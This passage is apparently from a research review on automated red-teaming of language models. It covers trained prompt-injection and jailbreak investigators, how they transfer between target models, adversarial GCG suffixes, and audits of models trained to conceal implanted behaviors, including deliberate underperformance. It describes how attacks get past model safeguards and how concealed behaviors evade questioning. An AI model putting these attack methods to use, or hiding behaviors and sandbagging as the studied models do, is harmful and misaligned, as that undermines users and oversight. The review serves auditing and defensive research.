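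Reinforcement learning needed few queries. Huang and colleagues sampled 32 messages for each conversation and went through the data three times, so the one-message policy needed at most about 7,000 queries for backing down and 1,900 for the preference task. A policy that writes two messages needs roughly twice as many. The fine-tuned model needed 140,000 conversations per target, as many queries as 20 of the one-message policies for backing down. It would have to serve more than 20 such tasks to need fewer queries overall, and it also found far fewer failures on these two tasks.

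The trained policies were tested on the same conversations they were trained on, so the 42% doesn't measure transfer. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants a list of one model's failures, since each failure is real however the policy found it.

The side experiment that trained on a single conversation comes closer. Against one target, a Mistral model, those policies succeeded on about 30% of all 73 conversations, compared with 58% after training on the full set and 2.7% for the untrained model. Training on one conversation therefore gave about half the improvement of training on all 73, although the result varied a lot with the choice of conversation. Huang and colleagues found that their policies tend to settle on one message pattern and use it for everything. That would explain why a policy works so well on a new disputed fact, but it gives little reason to expect success with a different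 fault.

Only the model fine-tuned on general chat was tested on behaviors it had never trained on, and its results were mixed. It was better than the untrained model at making targets back down (10% against 2%) but worse at making them ignore a user's preference (0% against 8%). A plausible reason is that it learned to guess the user's message from the assistant's reply. This would help more with backing down, where the typical reply admits an error, than with ignoring a preference, where the reply can be almost any text.

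These numbers are much lower than the 81.7% that Li and colleagues got from fine-tuning alone, but Huang and colleagues count single attempts, while the 81.7% is a success@25. If every false belief were equally hard to elicit, a success rate of 6.6% per prompt would give the same success@25.

### Behaviors that a model conceals

So far the targets have been ordinary models with ordinary faults, but an auditor may also worry about a behavior that someone trained into a model and that the model won't admit to. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 56 such models. They implanted each of 14 behaviors, including flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training on example conversations or on synthetic documents. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways, which makes four models per behavior.

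Before concealment training, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of direct test questions, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. After the more effective of the two kinds of concealment training, the rates were about 2% and 1%. An auditor therefore has to get the model to show the behavior rather than rely on direct questions.

Some behaviors are easy to elicit. A model trained to flatter users does so in nearly every reply. Others depend on context. For example, one model gives only enthusiastic feedback to users who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. This behavior doesn't appear unless a prompt mentions that employer, and ordinary questioning often misses such behaviors completely.

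Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools with an agent that chats with the model, keeps notes and then makes up to ten guesses about the hidden behavior. They gave the agent written instructions but did not train it for the task. With chat alone, one of its guesses was right about 37% of the time. The best tools raised that above 50%. These tools have an auxiliary model generate a wide range of prompts, run them all and give the results to the agent.

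One of the tools uncovered the Anthropic trigger by having the target write messages from imaginary users. The target's training conversations had involved Anthropic staff, so it wrote messages from users who said they worked there. When the tool sent those messages back, the target gave the flattering replies.

A trained investigator would have trouble finding that trigger through reward alone. Suppose that one in 10,000 of its early prompts mentions working at Anthropic (an invented figure). With groups of 64 prompts, only about one group in 160 would contain a success, so this is close to a cold start. The fluency term used by Li and colleagues might help a little despite its small weight, because a model trained on conversations containing the trigger may assign it a higher probability than other models do.

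How much a trained policy adds depends heavily on the behavior description, which the AuditBench agent doesn't get. An investigator given the description "praises Anthropic researchers excessively" already has the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their own models with an automated pipeline that was given each behavior and generated scenarios to bring it out. All 56 models showed their behavior at well above the original Llama's rate. So with a full description, prompting is enough, and a trained policy has little to add. A useful test would describe the behavior without the trigger, as in "gives undeserved praise".

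None of these studies tests a trained elicitation policy on models with concealed behaviors. Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues train prompting policies but use them on ordinary models, while Sheshadri and colleagues study models with concealed behaviors but without a trained policy. These studies therefore don't show whether training helps an investigator elicit concealed behaviors, familiar or new.

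### Training a model to report on itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of one base model to give each a known behavior. They then trained a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own behavior when asked. They hope the same adapter will work on a copy with an unknown behavior.

Unlike an investigator, this method changes the target's weights and produces a description instead of a prompt. But it is also trained once and relies on transfer afterward, so the same question about new cases applies.

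Shenoy and colleagues measured transfer with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using new behaviors from the training set's categories and, as a more distant test, AuditBench.

| Training data | New behaviors, familiar categories | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| One category | 20.5% | 1.9% |
| Best result with more categories | 64.4% (seven) | 10.0% (five) |

More variety in training kept helping nearby, while the AuditBench score stopped improving after five categories.

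The adapter did better with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, correctly describing the hidden behavior at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. Adding it to the AuditBench agent raised the success rate to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. It also gave a weak signal on two models that deliberately underperform to hide their abilities, a behavior that ten earlier methods had failed to detect reliably. For those two models, 33% of responses described some form of this behavior, but so did 16% of responses from AuditBench models that don't underperform.

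Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested how reliable this transfer is. They applied the released Qwen adapter to seven models with hidden behaviors. Three of the behaviors came from the adapter's training family. The score is the share of 100 questions for which at least one of five answers described the behavior.

| Hidden behavior | Adapter's training family | Score |
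|---|---|---|
| Inserts French phrases | Inside | 100% |
| Formats replies as terminal sessions | Inside | 100% |
| Phrases replies as requests for cooperation | Inside | Near 0% |
| Switches entirely to French | Outside | 0% |
| Gives false answers | Outside | 8% |
| Gives harmful advice | Outside | 37% |
| Brings up German nationalism | Outside | 33% |

Even the two perfect scores may not show transfer. When Kutsyk and Zieliński reran the default data split from the released code, both models were in the adapter's training set, though they couldn't confirm that the released adapter had used that split. If it did, the only remaining case from inside the family is a failure. Three cases are too few to overturn the 64.4% average that Shenoy and colleagues found on new behaviors in familiar categories, but they suggest that such an average can hide complete misses.

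The adapter's score also depends on how the behavior was implanted. When Kutsyk and Zieliński implanted the French phrases again in the same base model, but with a different fine-tuning configuration, the score fell from 100% to 10%. They suspected the cause was that their configuration had skipped the last ten layers, which the adapter might need to read, but including those layers didn't help.

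On the two models where the adapter scored about zero, at least 99% of its answers confidently named the wrong behavior, which is worse for an auditor than no answer. Shenoy and colleagues likewise found that their adapters tend to report behaviors from the training set when applied to models that don't have them.

Kutsyk and Zieliński propose instead training a new adapter for each model, using the data that the model was fine-tuned on. Over the seven models and a control without a hidden behavior, this averaged 66%, compared with 39% for the shared adapter, and never fell below 10%. Wrong claims about behavior dropped from 59% of all answers to 29%, although independent raters found a smaller improvement, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. One result suggests that the adapter does more than summarize the training data, since its reports of one model's behavior stayed rare until the model had learned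 that behavior, even though the data was the same throughout.

This works better because it depends less on transfer. It is the self-report version of per-instance search, and it requires fine-tuning data that an outside auditor often won't have.

Implanted behaviors are also more convenient to study than those in real audits because someone chose them in advance. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public repository and measured how each one's safety had shifted from its base model in 13 categories. They trained adapters to report these shifts and found that the adapters also worked on unseen models and unseen categories. Part of their test only requires reporting whether a model became safer or riskier in a given category, which is much easier than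 naming an unknown behavior.

In Kutsyk and Zieliński's comparison, both the shared and the per-model adapters recover the behavior but not its trigger, and both often give a false trigger. For example, a model may correctly report that it switches to French but be wrong about when. An auditor with such a report still needs a prompt that elicits the behavior. A trained investigator could use the report as its behavior description, but neither Kutsyk and Zieliński nor Shenoy and colleagues try this.

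## Experiments on unseen target models

Yin and colleagues tested whether their prompt-injection investigator transfers zero-shot to new target models. They trained the investigator, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, against three OpenAI models in turn, ending with GPT-5.6-Terra. They then froze its weights and ran it on six models that were not used in its training.

The test used the 560 cases in AgentDyn, with ten sampled prompts per case. A prompt succeeded if the agent carried out the planted task.

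### Six new targets and a seventh

| Target | Success@1 | Success@10 | Success@10 if all cases were equally easy | Untrained investigator, success@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | about 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | about 100% | 0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 91% | 0% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 78% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 55% | 0% |
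| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 49% | 0% |

(The fourth column is a calculation from the second.)

The investigator's success@10 is 45.0% on GPT-5.6-Terra, the target it trained on, and higher on three of the six new targets. One of those three is a Qwen model fine-tuned with SecOPD, a defense built to resist prompt injections that adapt to it.

Nearly all of the success in the table comes from training. The untrained investigator succeeded in one of the 560 cases on Muse-Spark-1.2 and in none on the other targets. AgentDyn's standard fixed attack failed on every target except the SecOPD model, where it worked 3.6% of the time.

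Refusal to write the prompts probably isn't the main reason for the untrained model's zero scores. An investigator trained only against the weaker GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts on GPT-5.6-Terra, even though it was by then writing attacks that worked on GPT-5-nano. Willingness to write injections was clearly not enough to succeed against GPT-5.6-Terra, and it probably would not have been enough against GPT-6-Luna or Gemini either.

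The range of 21.8% to 95.4% excludes an appendix result for GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the same family as GPT-5.6-Terra. When Yin and colleagues ran the investigator on it, success@10 was only 7.3%, so success on one model evidently doesn't guarantee similar success on another from the same developer and generation. Three of the six models in the table are also "flash" versions, a label developers usually give to their smaller and faster models, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models from those companies.

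The investigator's prompts come from the same distribution for every target, so the differences between rows reflect differences between the targets and don't measure how well the policy transferred. DeepSeek-v4-flash, for example, may just be easy to inject. Measuring transfer would require comparing each row with an investigator trained on that target, and Yin and colleagues have that comparison only for Muse-Spark-1.2.

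### Where the successes fall

On Muse-Spark-1.2, one prompt in seven works. If every case were equally easy, ten independent prompts would succeed at least once in

$$1-(1-0.142)^{10}\approx 78\%$$

of cases. The measured figure is 35.5%. The successes must therefore be concentrated in some of the cases. Dividing 14.2 by 35.5 gives the average success rate within the cases where anything worked, which is 40%. So on about a third of the cases the investigator succeeds with four prompts in ten, and on the other two thirds it fails ten times out of ten.

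Mixing easy and hard task domains could explain some of this, but not much. On the GitHub tasks alone, success@1 is 23.1%. If each try independently had that chance of success, the success rate over ten tries would be about 93%, but the measured rate is 46.7%.

The new target does not cause the concentration either. GPT-5.6-Terra shows the same pattern, with 87% predicted and 45.0% measured, and in cases where any prompt works, about four in ten again do. The investigator seems to have a fairly narrow repertoire that suits certain cases well, and it uses the same repertoire on new targets.

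For an auditor, this means that sampling more prompts from the same investigator is a poor way to find more failures. On GPT-5.6-Sol, going from five attempts to ten raised the success rate from 5.7% to 7.3%. A second investigator that tends to write different prompts would probably find more, although Yin and colleagues don't try combining investigators.

### New tasks on new targets

Because the investigator trained only on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, its Daily Life and Shopping scores on a new target show how it does when both the tasks and the target are held out. These are the success@10 figures by domain:

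| Target | GitHub (trained tasks) | Daily Life | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (trained target) | 58.3% | 45.0% | 31.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 80.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 43.9% | 20.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 16.7% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 46.7% | 35.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 25.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 94.4% | 97.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 80.0% | 97.5% | 82.8% |

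On the trained target, the Daily Life score is 77% of the GitHub score and the Shopping score is 54% of it. These ratios would stay about the same on every other target if changing the target and changing the domain lowered scores independently, but would fall if each change made the other's effect larger.

They fall sharply on GPT-6-Luna, to 59% and 19%. The investigator does better on GPT-6-Luna than on its own training target when the tasks are familiar, but less than half as well on Shopping. The drop is similar or worse on GLM-5.3-flash and GPT-5.6-Sol.

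The other four targets don't. Muse-Spark-1.2 has nearly the same ratios as the trained target (76% and 54%), and on Gemini-3.6-flash both ratios are 78%. The SecOPD model is easier to inject on unfamiliar tasks. DeepSeek-v4-flash is so close to 100% everywhere that it couldn't show a drop.

So compounding can be severe, but it doesn't happen on every target. Where it does happen, transfer may not be the cause. Some models may just be better defended in shopping tasks, in which case an investigator trained on Shopping would struggle there too. Nobody has trained one, so we can't tell from the table whether the domain is difficult in itself or only unfamiliar to the investigator.

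GPT-6-Luna's overall 47.3% is an average of 80% and 15%. The 15% is for shopping agents, so a tester who cares about those should expect the lower figure.

### Training further on a new target

An investigator that does poorly on a new target can still be a good starting point for training on that target. Yin and colleagues took the investigator that had finished training on GPT-5.6-Terra and trained it further on Muse-Spark-1.2, again using only GitHub tasks.

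| Tested on Muse-Spark-1.2 | GitHub | Daily Life | Shopping | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on it | 46.7% | 35.5% | 25.0% | 35.5% |
| After training on it | 100% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 82.3% |

Success@1 rose even more steeply, from 14.2% to 61.9%. The unchanged investigator had succeeded a little under half as often as the retrained version.

The experiment doesn't include an investigator trained from scratch on Muse-Spark-1.2, but the earlier training probably accounts for nearly all of the investigator's success on this target. The untrained model never succeeded on the target's GitHub tasks, so training from scratch would have been a cold start. Two existing methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both ended at 0% success from cold starts on GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra.

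The table also allows a better test of compounding, because both rows use the same target, so a domain that is hard on this model is hard in both. Before the extra training, the investigator's GitHub score was 47% of its later value. The share was 48% for Daily Life, so the new target lowered scores by about the same proportion on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones. It was 34% for Shopping, so there the two changes compounded. Success@1 shows the same pattern (28%, 25% and 11%). These figures come from one target and one training run, but they agree with the mixed results above.

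Meta has since released Muse-Spark-1.3, which it reports is more resistant to prompt injection. Without further training, the investigator trained on version 1.2 reached 73.9% on version 1.3, compared with 22.0% for the investigator whose training stopped at GPT-5.6-Terra. Version 1.3 is harder, since both investigators did worse on it than on version 1.2, but nearly all of the gain from training on version 1.2 carried over. This is probably the most common situation in practice, where a developer has an investigator trained on the last release and wants to check the next one.

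Training on GPT-5.6-Sol might also work. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to try it, but they point out that 7.3% is above the 6.1% at which training on GPT-5.6-Terra began. The comparison is more favorable on GitHub tasks alone, where the 6.1% was measured. The 7.3% covers all three domains, and on GitHub tasks GPT-5.6-Sol would start at 16.7%. Whether training would then succeed as it did on GPT-5.6-Terra is still a guess.

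They also don't report whether the investigator trained on Muse-Spark-1.2 still works on GPT-5.6-Terra. Anyone who plans to move one investigator from model to model would want to know whether training on a new target makes it worse on earlier ones. It is encouraging that training on GPT-5.6-Terra slightly improved the investigator's results on GPT-5.6-Luna, the previous target.

### A new benchmark with the old target

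Yin and colleagues ran two investigators on AgentDojo, each against the last target it had trained on.

| Investigator and target | AgentDyn, success@10 | AgentDojo, success@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 45.0% | 29.9% |

The untrained investigator scored zero on AgentDojo with both targets, as did the fixed attack.

The AgentDyn column includes tasks from training, which exaggerates the drop on AgentDojo. On GPT-5.6-Terra, the investigator scored 45.0% and 31.7% on the two AgentDyn domains that were new to it. It scored 29.9% on AgentDojo, just below the lower of these. Moving to a new benchmark therefore lowered the score only slightly more than moving to an unfamiliar domain within AgentDyn.

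The averages again combine very different success rates. On GPT-5.6-Terra, success@10 ranged from 17.7% in AgentDojo's office tasks (Workspace) to 91.4% in its Slack tasks, with banking and travel in between.

A much smaller change is to let the same target think for longer. The unchanged investigator's success@10 on GPT-5.6-Terra was 48.4% at low reasoning effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high. Success fell as effort rose, but not by enough for a developer to rely on reasoning effort as a defense.

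The experiments do not include AgentDojo with a target model that the investigator has never encountered. A tester who uses an investigator on an unknown product faces a new behavior and a new target at once, and the results on GPT-6-Luna are a reason not to estimate the combined loss by multiplying the losses from each change alone.

### An investigator trained on a weaker target

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, got much less consistent results. Their investigator, Slingshot, is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that converses with an agent and tries to get it to take an action it would normally refuse. Only the agent has access to tools, such as email and banking. A program, rather than a language model, determines success by checking whether the agent made the forbidden tool call.

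Slingshot's only training target was Qwen2.5-32B, with two sets of instructions, one telling it to be vigilant about security. The test used 41 tasks not used in training, with 100 attempts per task. Each row below compares Slingshot with the better of two untrained versions, one given a plain prompt and the other an adversarial one.

| Target | Untrained, success@1 | Slingshot, success@1 | Change in points |
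|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (trained target) | 1.7% | 67.0% | +65.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 57.8% | +31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 56.0% | +15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 45.4% | +18.2 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 39.2% | +19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 19.3% | +17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 14.4% | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 11.5% | +10.9 |
| Llama 70B | 2.1% | 5.6% | +3.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3% | 1.0% | −2.3 |
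| GPT-5 Nano | 2.6% | 0.3% | −2.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 |

The trained model gets 56.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the paper's headline results, compared with 40.7% for the untrained model with a plain prompt. Training adds about 10 points on average across the eleven new targets and 65 points on the trained target.

That contrast is large partly because of how Nellessen and Kachman chose the test tasks. They kept only tasks on which the untrained investigator succeeded in at most 6% of its attempts against Qwen2.5-32B, which guaranteed it a low score on that target. They did not filter this way for the other targets, and the same tasks turned out to be fairly easy on several of them. The gain on the trained target would have been smaller on an unfiltered set.

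The three negative results are small in points, but they matter. Refusals rose from 62% of attempts with the adversarially prompted untrained model to 99% with Slingshot on GPT-5 Nano, and from 70% to 99.5% on Claude 3 Haiku. Slingshot had settled on variants of one short style of prompt, which these two models refuse almost every time. An auditor relying on Slingshot alone would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 Nano is practically immune. In a different setting, with instructions planted in data, PISmith reached 95% success on GPT-5 Nano after training an investigator directly against it.

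On one target, Llama 70B, Slingshot raised success@1 from 2.1% to 5.6%, but success@10 fell from 14.4% to 13.4%. Training made success more reliable on a few tasks but did not extend it to new ones.

Whether a new target belongs to the same model family as the training target predicts little about how well a policy transfers. Slingshot does far better on DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash than on other sizes of the Qwen model it was trained against (14 and 72 billion parameters). Nellessen and Kachman suggest that targets share weaknesses when their developers used similar safety data. This is plausible but untested.

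The Slingshot paper also emphasizes its result on Meta-SecAlign, a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned against prompt injection. Slingshot succeeds on it 39.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% on the original Llama. The paper takes this as a sign that training against one threat can weaken a model against another. That may be true, but most of the difference existed before any investigator was trained. The untrained investigator succeeded 20.0% of the time on Meta-SecAlign and 0.6% on the original Llama. Meta-SecAlign's defense also depends on keeping untrusted text in a separate channel, and this test put everything in the ordinary one.

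Nellessen and Kachman made their pool of 575 tasks by varying the names and wording in a set of hand-written scenarios. Unless they put all variants of a scenario on the same side of the train/test split, some held-out tasks are near copies of training tasks. That would weaken the claim about new behaviors but not the one about new targets.

Any of several differences could explain why Yin and colleagues' investigator beat its baseline on every new target and Slingshot didn't. Yin and colleagues trained against GPT-5.6-Terra, which resists nearly all attacks, so prompts that succeed against it in training may rely less on any one model's peculiarities. Their method, PISmith, also gives the investigator a bonus for varied prompts when successes are scarce. The two papers study different attacks on different targets, and on most of Yin and colleagues' targets the untrained score was zero, so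 the trained score could not fall below it. The reward also matters somewhat. Removing a judge's score for the coherence of the attempt lowered Slingshot's success on the trained target from 67.0% to 58.5% and hurt its transfer.

### Transferring the choice of requests

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) transferred something much smaller, a neural network with about 2,200 weights. The network is trained as a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks from a set of options and favors those that have worked well. In each trial, it picks a harmful request and a way of disguising it from two large collections. The attacker, an ordinary language model that stays fixed throughout, then writes a prompt from them.

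Bandits were trained for 10,000 trials on one target model, then run for 5,000 trials on another without retraining. One version of the bandit favored exploring, and the other favored exploiting what had already worked.

| Trained on → tested on | Version | Random choice | Transferred bandit | Bandit trained on the test target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B → Mistral-7B | Exploring | 25.2% | 31.2% | 36.3% |
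| Llama-3-70B → Mistral-7B | Exploiting | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Mistral-7B → Llama-3-70B | Exploring | 8.8% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Mistral-7B → Llama-3-70B | Exploiting | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |

Zymet and colleagues summarize transfer by giving the success rate on the new target as a percentage of the same-target success rate. From Llama to Mistral, this is 86% for the exploring version and 98% for the exploiting one. From Mistral to Llama, it is 119% and 56%, respectively.

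These shares include successes that random choice would have had anyway. Bandits transferred from Llama to Mistral kept 54% and 96% of the improvement over random choice alone, and those transferred from Mistral to Llama kept 143% and 46%.

Figures above 100% probably arise because the two rates cover different periods. The same-target rate averages over all 10,000 trials, including the early ones before the bandit had learned anything, while the transferred bandit had finished learning before its test began. A fair comparison would use a fully trained bandit for both rates, which would lower all of these shares.

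The exploiting version's results fit the idea that a policy carries over better from a harder target to an easier one, but the exploring version shows the reverse, and two models are too few to settle the question. Going from the easier target to the harder one still helped here, since 25.4% is nearly three times the rate of random choice. The investigator trained only on GPT-5-nano gained nothing from moving to a harder target, so how much harder the new target is presumably matters.

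These numbers may also not carry over to investigators, because the bandit chooses the request as well as the disguise. It can raise its success rate by asking for things that models are less well trained to refuse, while an investigator with a fixed behavior description can't switch to an easier request. Choosing easier requests seems to be a large part of what the bandit learned. The exploiting version narrowed down to certain kinds of request, but against Mistral it still used about 480 different disguises in every 500 successes.

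Zymet and colleagues tested fixed requests for 400 behaviors from the public HarmBench collection and found a working prompt for all of them on Mistral-7B and for 93.4% on Llama-3-70B. But each bandit was tested on the same target it had trained on, and it had up to 150 attempts per behavior. With that many attempts, a prompt that works less than 2% of the time would be enough to reach 93.4%.

### Training on two targets at once

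*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) compares training on one target with training on two. The team built its system for a competition on attacking AI coding assistants. One part of the system, Red-DAT, uses a small, frozen Llama model as the attacker and trains a separate network to steer it over a five-turn conversation.

The steering network was trained on conversations with Llama 3.1 8B alone, on a mixture of conversations with Llama and Claude 3 Haiku, or on conversations with Llama first and then Haiku. None of the three training setups included Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Amazon Nova Pro.

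| Target | Success without steering | Change in points, Llama only | Change in points, mixed | Change in points, Llama then Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.25% | +1.25 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59.50% | +3.75 | +4.75 | +5.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.75% | +2.50 | +5.25 | −1.50 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 75.25% | +0.50 | +2.25 | +0.50 |

The mixture did best on both unseen targets. The sequence was slightly worse than no steering at all on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

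Horal and colleagues conclude that mixed data improves transfer, and the scores in the table favor it, but the differences are very small. Every percentage is a multiple of a quarter point, which suggests about 400 conversations per cell. With that many, chance alone would typically move the difference between two scores near 40% by three or four points. It is also unclear what the mixture was, because one passage describes all the reinforcement learning as running against Llama, while another describes data from both targets.

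One judge supplied the steering network's training reward and others scored the tests, so the gains can't come from exploiting the training judge. The network also beat the unsteered attacker on all four targets on a separate set of malicious goals that weren't used in training. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where both the goals and the target were new, the score rose from 30.5% to 33.5%, and for Nova Pro it rose from 66.25% to 70.25%.

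Even if all of these gains are real, the unsteered attacker reaches at least 87% of the steered attacker's success rate on unseen targets. Red-DAT barely improves results on the targets it trained on, so it had little improvement to transfer. Its small gains on unseen targets are therefore weak evidence of how mixed training would affect a stronger investigator.

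## Replaying fixed prompts on other models

Replaying prompts doesn't require an investigator, so it can also be used with methods that search for each prompt separately without training a policy. Most of the evidence on replay concerns one unusual kind of prompt, a harmful request followed by a string of near-random tokens that an optimizer picked.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Replayed prompts have an advantage over fresh ones, because somebody has usually sorted them first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator's prompts succeed on the old target 40% of the time. Prompts that worked there succeed on the new target 30% of the time, and prompts that failed there succeed 5% of the time. Fresh prompts then succeed on the new target at a rate of

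$$0.4\times 30\% + 0.6\times 5\% = 15\%.$$

Replaying only the old successes gives 30%. The policy is the same in both cases, and the whole difference comes from querying the old target to sort the prompts. A replay study that reports 30% and a policy study that reports 15% may therefore have used equally good prompt writers.

A fair comparison needs the same behaviors and the same new targets, since both vary widely in difficulty, and the same number of tries per behavior. Testers also have to count any queries they send to the new target before the official test. If a tester sends 50 prompts to a new model and reports the success rate of the best one, those 50 trials were a small search on that model.

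The new target's starting rate matters too. *AEGIS* (2025) gives an example from defense, using an instruction that helps a model detect prompt injections. It optimized the instruction on GPT-4.1-mini for eight rounds and then used it unchanged on three other models.

| Model | Injections detected, starting instruction | Injections detected, optimized instruction | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
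| GPT-4.1-mini (source) | 8% | 84% | 76 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 62% | 98% | 36 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 4% | 39% | 35 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% | 14 |

The optimized instruction raised the detection rate about half as much on Gemini-2.5-flash as on the model it was made for. Gemini-2.5-flash still reached a higher final rate because it was already detecting most injections, which also left it only 38 points to gain.

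### Suffixes from gradient search

The best-known search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG uses an open model's gradients to choose the tokens of a short suffix that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to comply.

Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix over 25 harmful requests. This produces a kind of minimal elicitation policy that appends the same string to any request, so it can work on new behaviors, unlike most replayed prompts. On 100 held-out requests, a suffix optimized and tested on Vicuna-7B succeeded 98% of the time, and one optimized and tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 84% of the time.

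To reach other models, they optimized suffixes on several open models together and sent them to closed ones. These are the success rates on 388 requests:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix from two Vicuna models | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from two Vicuna and two Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
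| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

(The paper's text gives higher figures for the bottom row, 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4.)

The rows allow different numbers of tries. The row for the Vicuna models shows the better of two suffixes, and the bottom row counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. PaLM-2 could also reply to each prompt up to eight times, so its 66.0% reflects up to 32 attempts per request.

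Adding the Guanaco models to the search raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, but slightly lowered it on GPT-4. The gain on Claude 1 is consistent with the idea that a prompt which works on several models works for a more general reason. Zou and colleagues also suggest that GPT models were easier to attack because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT outputs. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the success rate on PaLM-2, even allowing for the extra replies.

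During the four-model search, transfer to closed models improved for roughly the first half of the run and then declined, while the loss on the source models kept falling slowly. The later steps apparently overfit to quirks of the source models. Similar overfitting could occur if users of an investigator keep only the prompts that score highest on the training target.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how general these results were by making 63 suffixes with GCG and trying them on 13 open models. They measured how many percentage points each suffix added to a model's rate of harmful replies, as judged by a safety classifier. Suffixes optimized on Zou and colleagues' best combinations of source models added nothing, on average, on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and Starling-7B-beta.

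Those three models all went through preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example conversations were much easier to attack, including with suffixes developed on other models. Some of them refused plain harmful requests about as reliably as the preference-trained models did, so a model's refusals of such requests are a poor guide to whether replay will work on it.

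Suffixes also failed to transfer in either direction between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, even though they belong to the same family.

This failure is partly due to weak suffixes rather than poor transfer. When Meade and colleagues ran GCG directly on the larger Llama 2, the suffixes raised the success rate by only 4.0 points on average, or one extra success in 25 test requests, so there was hardly any effect to transfer. The failure of Vicuna suffixes on Llama 2 is better evidence of poor transfer, because GCG works well on Vicuna itself.

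Meade and colleagues also reran one of the original experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the original scoring, which looks for refusal phrases. Zou and colleagues had reported 88% success on the training requests. The best of three new suffixes reached 84.6%, but the three averaged 50.0%. On held-out requests, the best reached 59.7% and the average was 38.0%. A single published GCG figure can therefore be far higher than a typical run produces, even on the same target model.

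A later paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, claims that GCG suffixes are inherently universal and transferable, even when the search used one model and one request. This seems to contradict Meade and colleagues, but both claims can be true, since Meade and colleagues don't deny that transferable suffixes exist and say only that most GCG runs fail to find one. One good suffix may be enough for an attacker, but measuring how well a method transfers requires the average over runs. If the attacker has to try many suffixes on the new model to find the good one, those trials count as queries to that model.

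### Why some prompts carry over

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that predict success. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They then measured how each suffix moved a model's activations relative to the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

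How far a suffix pushed the activations away from refusal was the most consistent predictor of success. For new requests on the same Qwen model, a push one standard deviation larger was associated with about 21 times higher odds of success. For suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the odds were about 3.8 times higher. Similarity in meaning between the new and old requests explained less than 5% of the variation on any model.

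This helps explain how a suffix can work well on new behaviors but poorly on new target models. It acts on refusal in general, so the topic of the request hardly matters, but it does so through one particular model's refusal mechanism.

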